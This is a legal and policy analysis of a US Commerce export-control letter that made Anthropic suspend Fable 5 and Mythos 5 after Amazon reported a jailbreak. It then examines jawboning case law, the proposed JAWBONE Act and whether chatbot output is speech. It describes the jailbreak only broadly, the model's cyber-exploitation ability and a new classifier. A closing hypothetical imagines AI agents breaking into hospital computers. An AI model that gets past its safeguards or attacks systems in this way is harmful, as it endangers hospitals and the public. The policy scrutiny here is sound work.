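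AWS removed the models at Anthropic's request. No public evidence suggests that officials asked AWS to remove them, or that AWS relied on the clause in its standard terms about government requests. Officials had little reason to approach the hosts, because a single letter to Anthropic covered every platform. Otherwise they would have had to persuade three large companies and still deal with Anthropic's own website and apps.

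If Anthropic had ignored the letter, officials probably could also have used it as leverage over cloud providers, because a provider that knowingly kept supplying the models to foreign users would have risked penalties of its own.

The order did not affect Anthropic's older models, and there is no sign that any host interrupted its training runs.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The worry is serious because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A user who got past Fable's safeguards might gain abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. An administration official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the same level.

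Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says the company's reaction damaged the government's trust. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

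Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, describes the jailbreak as narrow. The company had reviewed a demonstration that uncovered a few minor, previously known flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said it knew of no universal jailbreak, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of cyberattack abilities.

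Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its first statement had not mentioned that, in one case, Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including several older Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with the report could repeat the comparison. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked questions that people defending software would normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions,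 though most of them had presumably not seen the report.

On the public evidence, this jailbreak does not seem to have been very dangerous. Officials may have had other evidence, or may have thought that an easy bypass found within days would soon lead to a worse one. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways to judge such a model. A government can ask whether the model adds to what an adversary could already do, or it can treat a sensitive ability as enough reason for control, regardless of who else offers it. Anthropic's comparison with other models is relevant to the first question, but it is a much weaker reply to an official who thinks all of these models are too risky. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about other companies' models as well.

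Concerns about China may also have played a part. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive access to Mythos. Officials approved the list, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Some news outlets identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. Another report said a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Hoefer notes that it rested on a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

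A worry about Chinese access would explain Commerce's restriction on foreigners better than a worry about the jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the jailbreak too. But officials had asked for a complete withdrawal on Friday, and the licence requirement for foreigners led to one. Commerce had no power to recall an AI model and seems to have used export law as a substitute.

### Amazon as investor, supplier and source

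Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest as much as $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also rents Anthropic much of the computing power Anthropic uses and earns money by reselling its models. Amazon therefore had a lot to lose from the shutdown, so Jassy was probably not trying to cause one. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls, although he would almost certainly have known about the tension between Anthropic and the administration.

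Amazon has never publicly confirmed the calls. Its spokesperson said that, as a large cloud provider, it is often asked by governments for advice on security risks, and that it does not share the details. The statement does not make clear who approached whom. Fortune (2026) reported two days after the shutdown that it was unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable. If it had, the government would have been using one of Anthropic's main suppliers to look for grounds to act against Anthropic. The later account that Jassy raised the matter on an unrelated call suggests that the White House had not asked, but it comes from sources familiar with Amazon.

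Amazon did not need to be Anthropic's host to find the jailbreak, because Fable was on general sale. A developer with its own data centres would have been just as exposed to such a discovery. Amazon's ties to Anthropic probably made officials more willing to believe the report. Sacks called the source a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, and a warning from a company with billions invested in Anthropic is harder to dismiss than one from a rival.

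Reporting a security problem to the government is lawful, and Amazon had told Anthropic first. Amazon stepped back from the negotiations after the shutdown, but it helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence. By the end of June, it was also working with Anthropic, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would account for how far a jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would need to do, and how easily others could discover it.

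### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The letter stayed private until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The day before, Rozenshtein wrote that Commerce had a plausible legal framework, unlike the Pentagon when it tried to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. After it was published, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

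Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence" use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this section concerns users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick also applied it to users from other countries, including Britain and Japan. Commerce could answer that the section also covers the risk of diversion, and that a Chinese agency could use an account opened in London. But Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use. He also did not mention cybersecurity or Amazon's findings, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

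Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as well. Under one of its provisions, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), Commerce can place interim controls on an emerging technology if it is essential to national security. The provision helps explain why Commerce might control a new kind of AI model, but what Commerce controls must still be an export.

Export law fits a model's weights best, because the weights are the technology itself and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A deemed-export rule could therefore cover foreign employees of Anthropic who work directly with the weights. Ordinary users never receive the weights. They send a prompt to a model running on servers that Anthropic controls or rents, and they get back an answer.

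BIS's earlier positions suggest this is not an export. In a 2016 rule, it explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it, because the technology has not been revealed. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing controls did not cover it. The bill is modest evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

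Commerce's best reply may be that Fable is open to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A foreign laboratory that sends Fable enough questions could copy some of its abilities without seeing the weights, and Anthropic itself has complained about this. The Harvard essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. The regulations treat releasing source code, the instructions programmers write, to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export". They don't apply that rule to object code, the version a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If object code is exempt despite that risk, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make each chat with Fable a deemed export.

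Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be an export, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user receives the answer. But it would justify controlling only certain answers, not the whole model, unless Commerce could show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate those answers from the rest. Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not refer to particular answers.

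Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for widely disseminated software. But it could hardly claim to have disseminated the model to users while also making its better argument, that users never receive the model when they chat with it.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access. If he is right, Anthropic could lawfully have left Fable running for everyone outside the company. But it had only hours to decide, and few companies would risk criminal charges by relying on that reading.

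### What a court could review

Anthropic appears never to have challenged the letter in court. A challenge would have been harder to win than its case against Hegseth's boycott, which Judge Lin set aside under the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts actions under the Export Control Reform Act from that law's rulemaking requirements and judicial review provisions, so a company generally can't ask a judge to strike down an "is informed" letter as arbitrary or badly explained.

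Courts can probably still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their legal powers. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld a similar exemption in an earlier export law, partly because both kinds of claim were still available. Anthropic could have argued that Lutnick exceeded his powers by treating remote use as an export, or by applying a rule about certain countries to the whole world. But judges usually accept such a claim only when the official has broken a clear limit, and a limit that depends on a disputed reading of the word "release" may not be clear enough. Cremean (2026) expects courts to uphold agencies' decisions on exports.

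A constitutional claim would also have had problems. To argue retaliation, Anthropic could have cited its earlier dispute with the Pentagon, Hegseth's public celebration of the export order, and reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models. But officials had a specific security report from a credible source, and OpenAI soon faced government reviews too. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. These facts make it harder to argue that Commerce acted because of what Anthropic had said. Anthropic or its users might instead have argued that the order restricted speech directly. Courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, but no court seems to have decided whether that protection covers access to a model.

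One customer, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The US company had built its platform on Fable 5, and on 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

Legion's position resembles that of the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, because the letter did not restrict American users and Anthropic itself cut Legion off. But Legion had much better evidence that its injury was traceable to the letter. Anthropic had publicly stated that it disabled the models for everyone to comply, and a shutdown was a predictable result of an order the company could not apply user by user. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for a judge to vacate.

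### Questions from Congress

On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions and requested answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they understood the Act to require for emerging technology. They also asked whether anyone had invited Anthropic to pause or fix the model voluntarily before the order, and how long the company had been given.

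Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS can send an "is informed" letter without their formal approval, so it can restrict exports with less review than a licence application receives.

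Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. His answer does not contradict the press reports, since the call could have prompted an evaluation. But about a day passed between Jassy's call and the letter, which left little time for a new evaluation. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers later tested both its original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

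Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. In reply to a different member, Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the first weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. According to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts consider that impossible for any current model.

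On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. In a new letter, he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards, stayed offline. Releasing Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were, since Commerce could check a list of institutions but not the general public.

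Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements, and to alter the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, and to the three cloud platforms soon afterwards.

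Anthropic also promised designated officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so they could test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It also said it would share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, assign staff to joint research and set aside computing power for government testing. Anthropic presented these as its own commitments, partly building on work it already did with the government. It is unclear whether Commerce required any of them in return for lifting the controls.

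### Informal requests before and after the letter

A few weeks before the Fable launch, the government informally asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it quickly did so. That request concerned one customer, but on 12 June officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw its main new product three days after launch, over a weakness Anthropic considered minor, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

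The cost of agreeing probably explains most of the difference. If Anthropic's account of the 1 pm call is right, the lack of detail probably contributed too, because a company is unlikely to recall a product over a threat that nobody will describe. It is unclear whether officials had told Anthropic by then that they would otherwise impose export controls. When Lutnick put the demand in a letter backed by criminal penalties, Anthropic complied the same evening, though its view of the danger had not changed.

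The letter may make developers more likely to comply with future requests. In June Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. A person familiar with the order told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House". Asked in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

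A developer that receives a polite request from Commerce will now reasonably wonder whether a letter will follow. *Vullo* may not help the developer if officials are worried about a model's safety rather than the company's speech. When Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had ended, it said it was still coordinating with the government on which of its other Glasswing partners would get Mythos.

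## Remedies for those cut off, and the proposed JAWBONE Act

A customer that proves an official forced its provider to cut it off may still recover little or nothing. The permanent injunction that Kae Rosado and Mark Hodges obtained protects them from further pressure but does not compensate them for the months they were cut off. How much a customer can recover depends largely on whether it sues the provider, a state official or a federal one. In June 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would let people claim damages over federal pressure.

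### Suing the provider

Pressure from an official doesn't excuse a provider from its contract with a customer, unless a clause such as AWS's on government requests allows the cutoff. Even a customer that wins its claim usually can't recover lost revenue under the standard terms, which also cap most other damages at a year's fees.

An AI developer would probably rather have its service back. An arbitrator can order AWS to restore it, but only after finding that AWS had no right to end it. AWS could then end the service again with 30 days' notice under its standard terms. A developer may also hesitate to sue a company whose chips it still needs.

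### State officials and qualified immunity

Section 1983, an 1871 federal civil rights law, lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights while acting under state law. Courts can award damages as well as injunctions. The Eleventh Amendment generally protects states and their agencies from such suits in federal court, and in 2021 a judge dismissed the NRA's claims against New York's Department of Financial Services and Governor Cuomo on that ground. Vullo, whom the NRA had sued personally, remained a defendant.

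Officials sued personally can claim qualified immunity, which shields them from damages unless they violated a right so "clearly established" at the time that every reasonable official would have known the conduct was unlawful. An official who coerces a company in a new way may therefore owe nothing, even if a court later rules the method unlawful.

That is how Vullo escaped liability after the Supreme Court sent the case back. In the Second Circuit's *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025), Judge Denny Chin accepted that the NRA had adequately alleged coercion and retaliation, but found that no case before the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling had clearly established that Vullo's conduct was unlawful. She had pressed insurers, which did not carry the NRA's speech, to stop writing policies. In the court's earlier coercion cases, officials had pressed either the speaker or a company that carried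 the speech. For example, police had pushed a filmmaker to take a video off the internet, and a village trustee had pressed a chamber of commerce over a critical advertisement in its newspaper.

*Backpage v. Dart* was the closest earlier case, but Chin thought Dart had restricted speech more directly by stopping people from paying for ads. He also pointed out that in 2022 three appeal judges had found no violation in Vullo's conduct, so an official could hardly have been certain in 2018 that it was a violation.

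Chin's point about the judges is stronger than his distinction between insurance and advertising. The NRA (2026) argued in its reply brief to the Supreme Court that this distinction would protect an anti-abortion governor who coerced insurers into dropping an abortion-rights group because of its speech. The Court declined to hear the appeal on 23 February 2026, almost eight years after the NRA sued. The NRA's damages claim against Vullo therefore failed before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

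The outcome is less discouraging for an AI developer cut off today. Chin treated the 2024 decision as settling the law, so a state regulator who coerced a cloud host in 2026 would struggle to argue that the law was unclear. The regulator could still point to differences between the two cases, since courts expect earlier cases to match closely. Chin also gave some weight to the NRA-endorsed policies being illegal, which would help an official responding to a real violation by the developer.

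### Federal officials

Section 1983 does not generally apply to federal officials. In *Bivens*, a 1971 case about an unlawful search, the Supreme Court let a man seek damages from federal agents, but it has since refused nearly every request to extend that ruling, including one in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) to cover First Amendment retaliation. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government over some wrongs by its employees, but it excludes claims for interference with contract rights, which pressing a host to drop a customer closely resembles. The Administrative Procedure Act, which Anthropic used against Hegseth's boycott, doesn't provide money damages either.

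The remaining remedy is an injunction. In its summary of the Cruz–Wyden bill, the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) notes that injunctions prevent only ongoing or future conduct, so a court may be powerless once the official has left office. That isn't always the case, and in Rosado, Bondi's and Noem's successors replaced them as defendants. But an injunction does little for a developer whose training run stopped months ago and whose chips now belong to someone else.

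### What the JAWBONE Act would prohibit

The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), short for the Justice Against Weaponized Bureaucratic Overreach to Networked Expression Act, would forbid federal agencies, officers and employees from coercing broadcasters, providers of an "interactive computer service" and providers of AI systems into taking a "content action". Contractors and consultants count as federal employees, but state officials do not. The text does not mention members of Congress or their staff, so a court might well exclude them.

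The JAWBONE Act would cover attempts, so an official could violate it even if the host ignored the threat. However, only a "person aggrieved" could sue, and Congress cannot waive the injury that standing requires. After a failed attempt, showing an injury would be easier for the host than for the customer it had kept.

The bill defines "coerce" as taking a "harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action", or threatening or implying one. Three of its eight factors resemble ones the Supreme Court endorsed in *Vullo*: tone, regulatory authority and any mention of adverse consequences. The bill omits the fourth *Vullo* factor, whether the company perceived a threat. This omission may help plaintiffs because companies rarely admit to being afraid. A new factor is whether the message led a company to act against its own policies, as Facebook apparently did when it removed Rosado's group.

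Other factors protect officials who state that a message has no legal force, supply useful facts or help a company comply with the law. The definition does not mention rewards. Vullo's alleged offer of leniency would probably still qualify as coercion, because it implied enforcement against insurers that refused. Offering a host a new federal contract if it drops a customer might not qualify.

### Cloud hosts and training runs

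The bill takes its definition of an interactive computer service from Section 230, which covers services that give multiple users access to a computer server. That closely describes a cloud host, and Amazon invoked Section 230 against Parler. A host that only rents out machines is probably not a provider of an AI system, but it doesn't need to be one for the bill to apply.

It is less clear whether the bill protects workloads or only speech. For an interactive computer service, a content action includes removing protected expression and "terminating or suspending an information content provider". Under Section 230, an information content provider is anyone at least partly responsible for creating information available online. A developer with a public chatbot probably qualifies, and one with a website almost certainly does.

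Read literally, the bill would forbid a federal official from threatening a host into dropping such a developer, even if the developer used the host only for training. Unless an exception applied, the ban would cover an official worried about safety as well as one who wanted to suppress speech. That goes further than *Vullo*. A court might read the bill more narrowly, because the bill's findings are about speech and it defines "information" as lawful expression protected by the First Amendment.

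The bill treats pressure on the developer itself differently. For an AI system, content actions include changing or removing what the system generates and limiting an information content provider's interaction with it. Pausing a training run does not clearly fit either description. An official who threatened AWS into evicting a developer might therefore break the law, while one who threatened the developer into stopping its training run might not. Cruz and Wyden probably did not intend this difference, which seems to result from applying a bill about speech to computing.

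The bill also leaves out many suppliers that a developer needs, including chipmakers, banks and insurers.

### The exceptions

As introduced, the bill exempts actions taken under a lawful investigation or to enforce federal or state law, provided they do not violate the First Amendment. It also exempts actions authorised by a warrant, and directions about an agency's own official use of a service or AI system. The last exception would probably cover the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits on military use, but not Hegseth's order that other companies stop dealing with the company. The official must prove that an exception applies.

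If the bill as introduced had been law, it might have applied to earlier cases as follows:

| Episode | Would the bill have applied? |
|---|---|
| Dart's letter to Visa and Mastercard | No. Dart was a county official, and the bill does not cover card companies. |
| The call to Amazon about WikiLeaks | Doubtful. The bill may exclude Senate staff, who apparently made no threat. |
| Bondi's demand that Apple remove ICEBlock | Probably, unless her department proved an exception. |
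| Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic | Probably for cloud providers, but not for most other contractors. |
| The call asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | Only if officials threatened or implied some consequence. |
| Commerce's letter about Fable 5 | Probably not, if export law authorised it and it did not violate the First Amendment. |

### Damages and early evidence

A successful plaintiff could recover compensatory damages, legal costs and attorney fees, but not punitive damages, and a court could also issue an injunction. Plaintiffs seeking damages would not have to show that the pressure will recur, which was one of the obstacles in *Murthy*, but they would still have to trace the cutoff to the official.

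To help with tracing, the bill would let a judge allow limited discovery when the defendant moves to dismiss the case. Discovery could last up to 30 days, with one possible extension of up to 30 more. Aaron has had trouble getting this kind of evidence in the ICEBlock case, and the bill would not guarantee it because the judge could still refuse discovery.

The customer could sue the agency as well as the individual official. The government would pay any damages awarded against an official, unless the official had acted in a "willful and wanton manner". In that case, the official would have to pay the damages and repay the cost of the defence. The bill rules out immunity based on an official's belief that the speech was unprotected. It doesn't otherwise mention qualified immunity, which agencies cannot claim.

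State attorneys general could also sue, but only on behalf of natural persons, so they could represent a chatbot's users but not the company that runs it. The bill sets no limit on compensatory damages, so a wrongful cutoff of a large AI developer could cost the government billions of dollars.

### A public record of official contacts

The JAWBONE Act would require federal agencies to report their communications with covered companies about expression on the companies' services, including moderation policies. Agencies would submit new communications to a central portal at least every 120 days, and a public website would summarise each one and identify any request for a content action. Senior members of two congressional committees would see the full records at least once a year, and inspectors general would audit the agencies every two years.

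The bill's reporting system could tell a developer that an official had contacted its host, but agencies could withhold classified material, remove details that freedom-of-information law exempts, and leave out contacts covered by the bill's exceptions. The system would also rely partly on employees reporting their own calls. It covers only messages from officials to companies, so Amazon's call to the White House about Fable 5 would not appear. An official's request that a host stop a training run might not appear either if the official never mentioned anything the model might say.

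A company could submit a complaint through the website, and the director of the White House science office would have 15 days to forward a valid complaint to the agency's inspector general and to Congress. The bill includes a promise that the government won't retaliate, but a host with large federal contracts might still be reluctant to complain.

### Support and objections

The bill has unusually broad support. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for JAWBONE* (2026) includes endorsements from the American Civil Liberties Union and FIRE, and the technology trade group NetChoice also supports the bill. Cruz had criticised the broadcasting regulator Brendan Carr, a fellow Republican, for pressing broadcasters over their programmes. Calvert attributes Cruz's position partly to the risk that Democrats would later use the same methods.

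In Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026), Mike Masnick likes the bill's focus on coercion but expects weak lawsuits and burdensome compliance work. He notes that the *Murthy* plaintiffs had extensive discovery, which he says turned up nothing. That is a fair warning about early discovery, but it applies less to a cloud cutoff, where a single email might be enough to show whether an official caused it.

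A more serious objection is that officials might stop giving useful warnings. EFF welcomes the bill but warns that treating every contact as unconstitutional would discourage good-faith information sharing. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, worries especially about AI. According to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026), she gave the example of an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. She said that because no federal AI standards exist, the employee would have no law to enforce and could be sued.

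Her example is imperfect because a mere request isn't coercion under the bill, and federal law already restricts some information about enrichment. But the bill also covers implied threats, and a company could easily read one into a request from a department that regulates it or buys from it. An expert with an urgent concern about a model might wait for a lawyer before calling. Clearer protection for factual warnings would reduce this risk without protecting threats.

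Cruz disagreed with Cantwell's reading and said the bill gives officials no excuse to suppress opinions under a "phony pretense of safety or national security". But he promised to work with her on how the bill applies to AI.

### Where the bill stands

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill 18 to 10 on 16 September 2026, with three Democrats joining the Republicans. It first rejected, 15 to 13, a Cantwell amendment that would have removed the references to communications with AI providers and the disclosure portal. Roll Call reports that the approved version narrows the law-enforcement exception so that it covers only federal law, which means a federal official could no longer invoke it by citing enforcement of a state's AI law.

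The full Senate appears not to have voted on the bill by early December. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, and Cruz and Wyden would then have to reintroduce it.

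## Four ways an official might get an AI workload stopped

An official who wants an AI workload stopped may be trying to punish the developer, suppress the model's output or prevent harm. If the aim is to punish the developer for something its chief executive said, the developer can have a First Amendment claim even if the workload isn't speech, as Anthropic's win over Hegseth's boycott showed. If the official is responding to a real emergency rather than to anything the company said, the developer has a claim only if stopping the workload restricts speech, which is unsettled for chatbots and doubtful for most other workloads.

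### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) gave its closest guidance in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about Texas and Florida laws that limited how large social media platforms could moderate their users' posts. The Court sent both states' cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority also explained that Facebook and YouTube engage in expression when they select, rank and remove posts in their main feeds under their own written standards. It compared the platforms with a newspaper choosing its articles and a parade organiser choosing the marchers. It contrasted them with a shopping mall that had to admit people handing out leaflets, and with law schools that had to let military recruiters hold interviews, because neither the mall nor the schools expressed anything by doing so.

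An AI developer also sets standards when it trains its model to refuse some requests and to handle disputed subjects in a certain way. An official who ordered it to change those choices would be doing something close to what Texas did. A host that rents machines to almost anyone looks more like the mall, so the developer probably has a better speech claim than its host.

The majority in *Moody* did not address feeds that respond only to what users do. Justice Barrett, writing separately, asked whether any person has made an expressive choice if a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which posts qualify. A court could ask the same about a chatbot's answers, most of which no employee foresaw. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) reads the decision as protecting mainly a platform's enforcement of its own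 guidelines. *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (Techdirt, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal court in San Jose treated blocking content as protected but recommending it as unprotected. The article strongly disagrees with the ruling.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned whether a chatbot's output is speech. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become addicted to a chatbot, died by suicide. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's messages. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, let the company assert its users' rights but said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

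Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, replies that stringing words together is speech, and that the harder question is who is speaking. He also thinks the company gave up some of its strongest arguments by not claiming to publish the messages itself. The case settled in January 2026, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

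Other courts have not settled the matter either. A Georgia state court suggested that chatbot output could be expressive, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025). Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) found no definitive guidance by July. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defence against a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University, and that she disputes the defence.

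Opponents of First Amendment protection for model output say that a model has nothing to express. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in *Garcia* that a language model produces text statistically, without human intent, and that copyright law already excludes work no human created. EFF answers that people make expressive choices when they build and use a chatbot, and warns that without protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also argues that the output is speech, not conduct, and that the alternative is to let officials decide what a model may produce.

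EFF's side seems stronger, at least for ordinary conversation. A user's interest in reading an answer about tax policy does not obviously depend on whether a person wrote it, and an official who dislikes the answer has the same reason to suppress it either way. Even if such answers were protected speech, courts would still allow some restrictions when the government has a strong enough reason and acts narrowly.

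### Training runs and agents that attack computers

A training run has no audience yet, so the developer's best First Amendment argument may rest on the cases about computer code, but the appeals courts disagree about when code is protected. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers code that communicates something to people, even though the code also makes a machine do things. In February 2026, the Third Circuit rejected that approach in a case about files for 3D-printing guns and required further signs that the code was expressive. Blackman and Flores (2026) filed *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* in August on behalf of Defense Distributed, the company that publishes the files, asking the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict.

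They stress that the files do nothing by themselves, since someone still has to supply software, a machine and materials. A developer could make the same argument about its model's weights. But nobody can learn much by reading billions of weights, whereas engineers can read a gun design, so even under *Junger* it is doubtful that weights communicate anything to a person. Both cases also concern publishing files, and an official who has a training run stopped does not prevent the developer from publishing its training code.

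The developer might compare stopping the training run to wrecking a printing press before the first edition. That argument would be good if the official feared the content of the finished model's output. It would be much weaker if the official feared that the model would help someone build a weapon or be hard to control, because the official would then be objecting to what the model could do.

An AI agent that is breaking into computers has the weakest claim of all. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986), a deputy sheriff had found prostitution at an adult bookshop, and New York sought to close the shop under a public health law. New York's highest court sided with the shop because an order against the sexual activity could have solved the problem without stopping the sale of books. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed 6–3, holding that the state did not have to choose the measure that least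 harmed bookselling, because the law was aimed at illegal conduct that expressed nothing.

*Arcara* therefore helps officials a good deal. If a developer's agents are attacking hospitals from the same account that serves its chatbot, a law against using computers that way might justify closing the whole account. The U.S. Supreme Court's dissenters objected that New York could close a bookshop for a year despite bookshops' role in free expression, and users of a popular chatbot could make a similar complaint.

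The ruling in *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc* has limits. O'Connor (1986) agreed with the majority but wrote that the First Amendment would apply if a city used a nuisance law as a pretext to close a shop because of its books. *Arcara* also fits poorly when the danger lies in the text. If a chatbot explains how to attack a hospital and a user then carries out the attack, an official who wants the chatbot stopped is objecting to what it wrote.

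### The emergency, and an official who only shares evidence

Suppose that at 9 pm on a Saturday, a federal cybersecurity office notices AI agents breaking into the computers of several hospitals. It traces them to machines that an AI developer rents from a large cloud provider on standard terms. The developer also uses that account to serve a chatbot to two million people and to train its next model, which it began six weeks ago. The developer's chief executive criticised the office before Congress last month. The cloud provider is waiting for the office's parent department to approve a licence to export chips to a data centre abroad.

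In the mildest version, an official emails the provider the addresses of the attacking machines, the times of the attacks and a sample of the traffic, but doesn't ask it to do anything. The provider can compare these with its own network records without opening the developer's files. If they match, it will probably suspend those machines within an hour or two, since cloud terms commonly allow immediate suspension over a security risk. If it can separate the agents from the developer's other workloads, it has little reason to suspend the chatbot or the training run.

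The provider also has to consider its own liability. In *Garcia*, Conway let a claim proceed that Google had aided Character Technologies, partly because Google had allegedly known the product was defective and supplied cloud services tailored to the company's needs. Goldman thinks the facts could have looked quite different with more evidence, and the case settled before a higher court could review the theory. Still, once a provider has read the logs, it can hardly tell the hospitals later that it did not know, so the evidence alone may give it a strong reason to cut off service.

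The developer could sue the provider for breach of contract, but the claim would be weak if the logs were accurate. A First Amendment claim against the official would be even weaker, because officials are allowed to give companies information. The developer's prospects would improve only if it could prove the official had distorted the logs to punish its chief executive.

### An official who mentions the licence

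Suppose the official telephones the provider, describes the attacks, asks it to cut the developer off, and adds that the export licence has just reached the official's desk. The provider's lawyers would notice the remark and probably advise suspending the whole account, since a partial suspension might not satisfy the department. The chatbot and the training run could be down within the hour.

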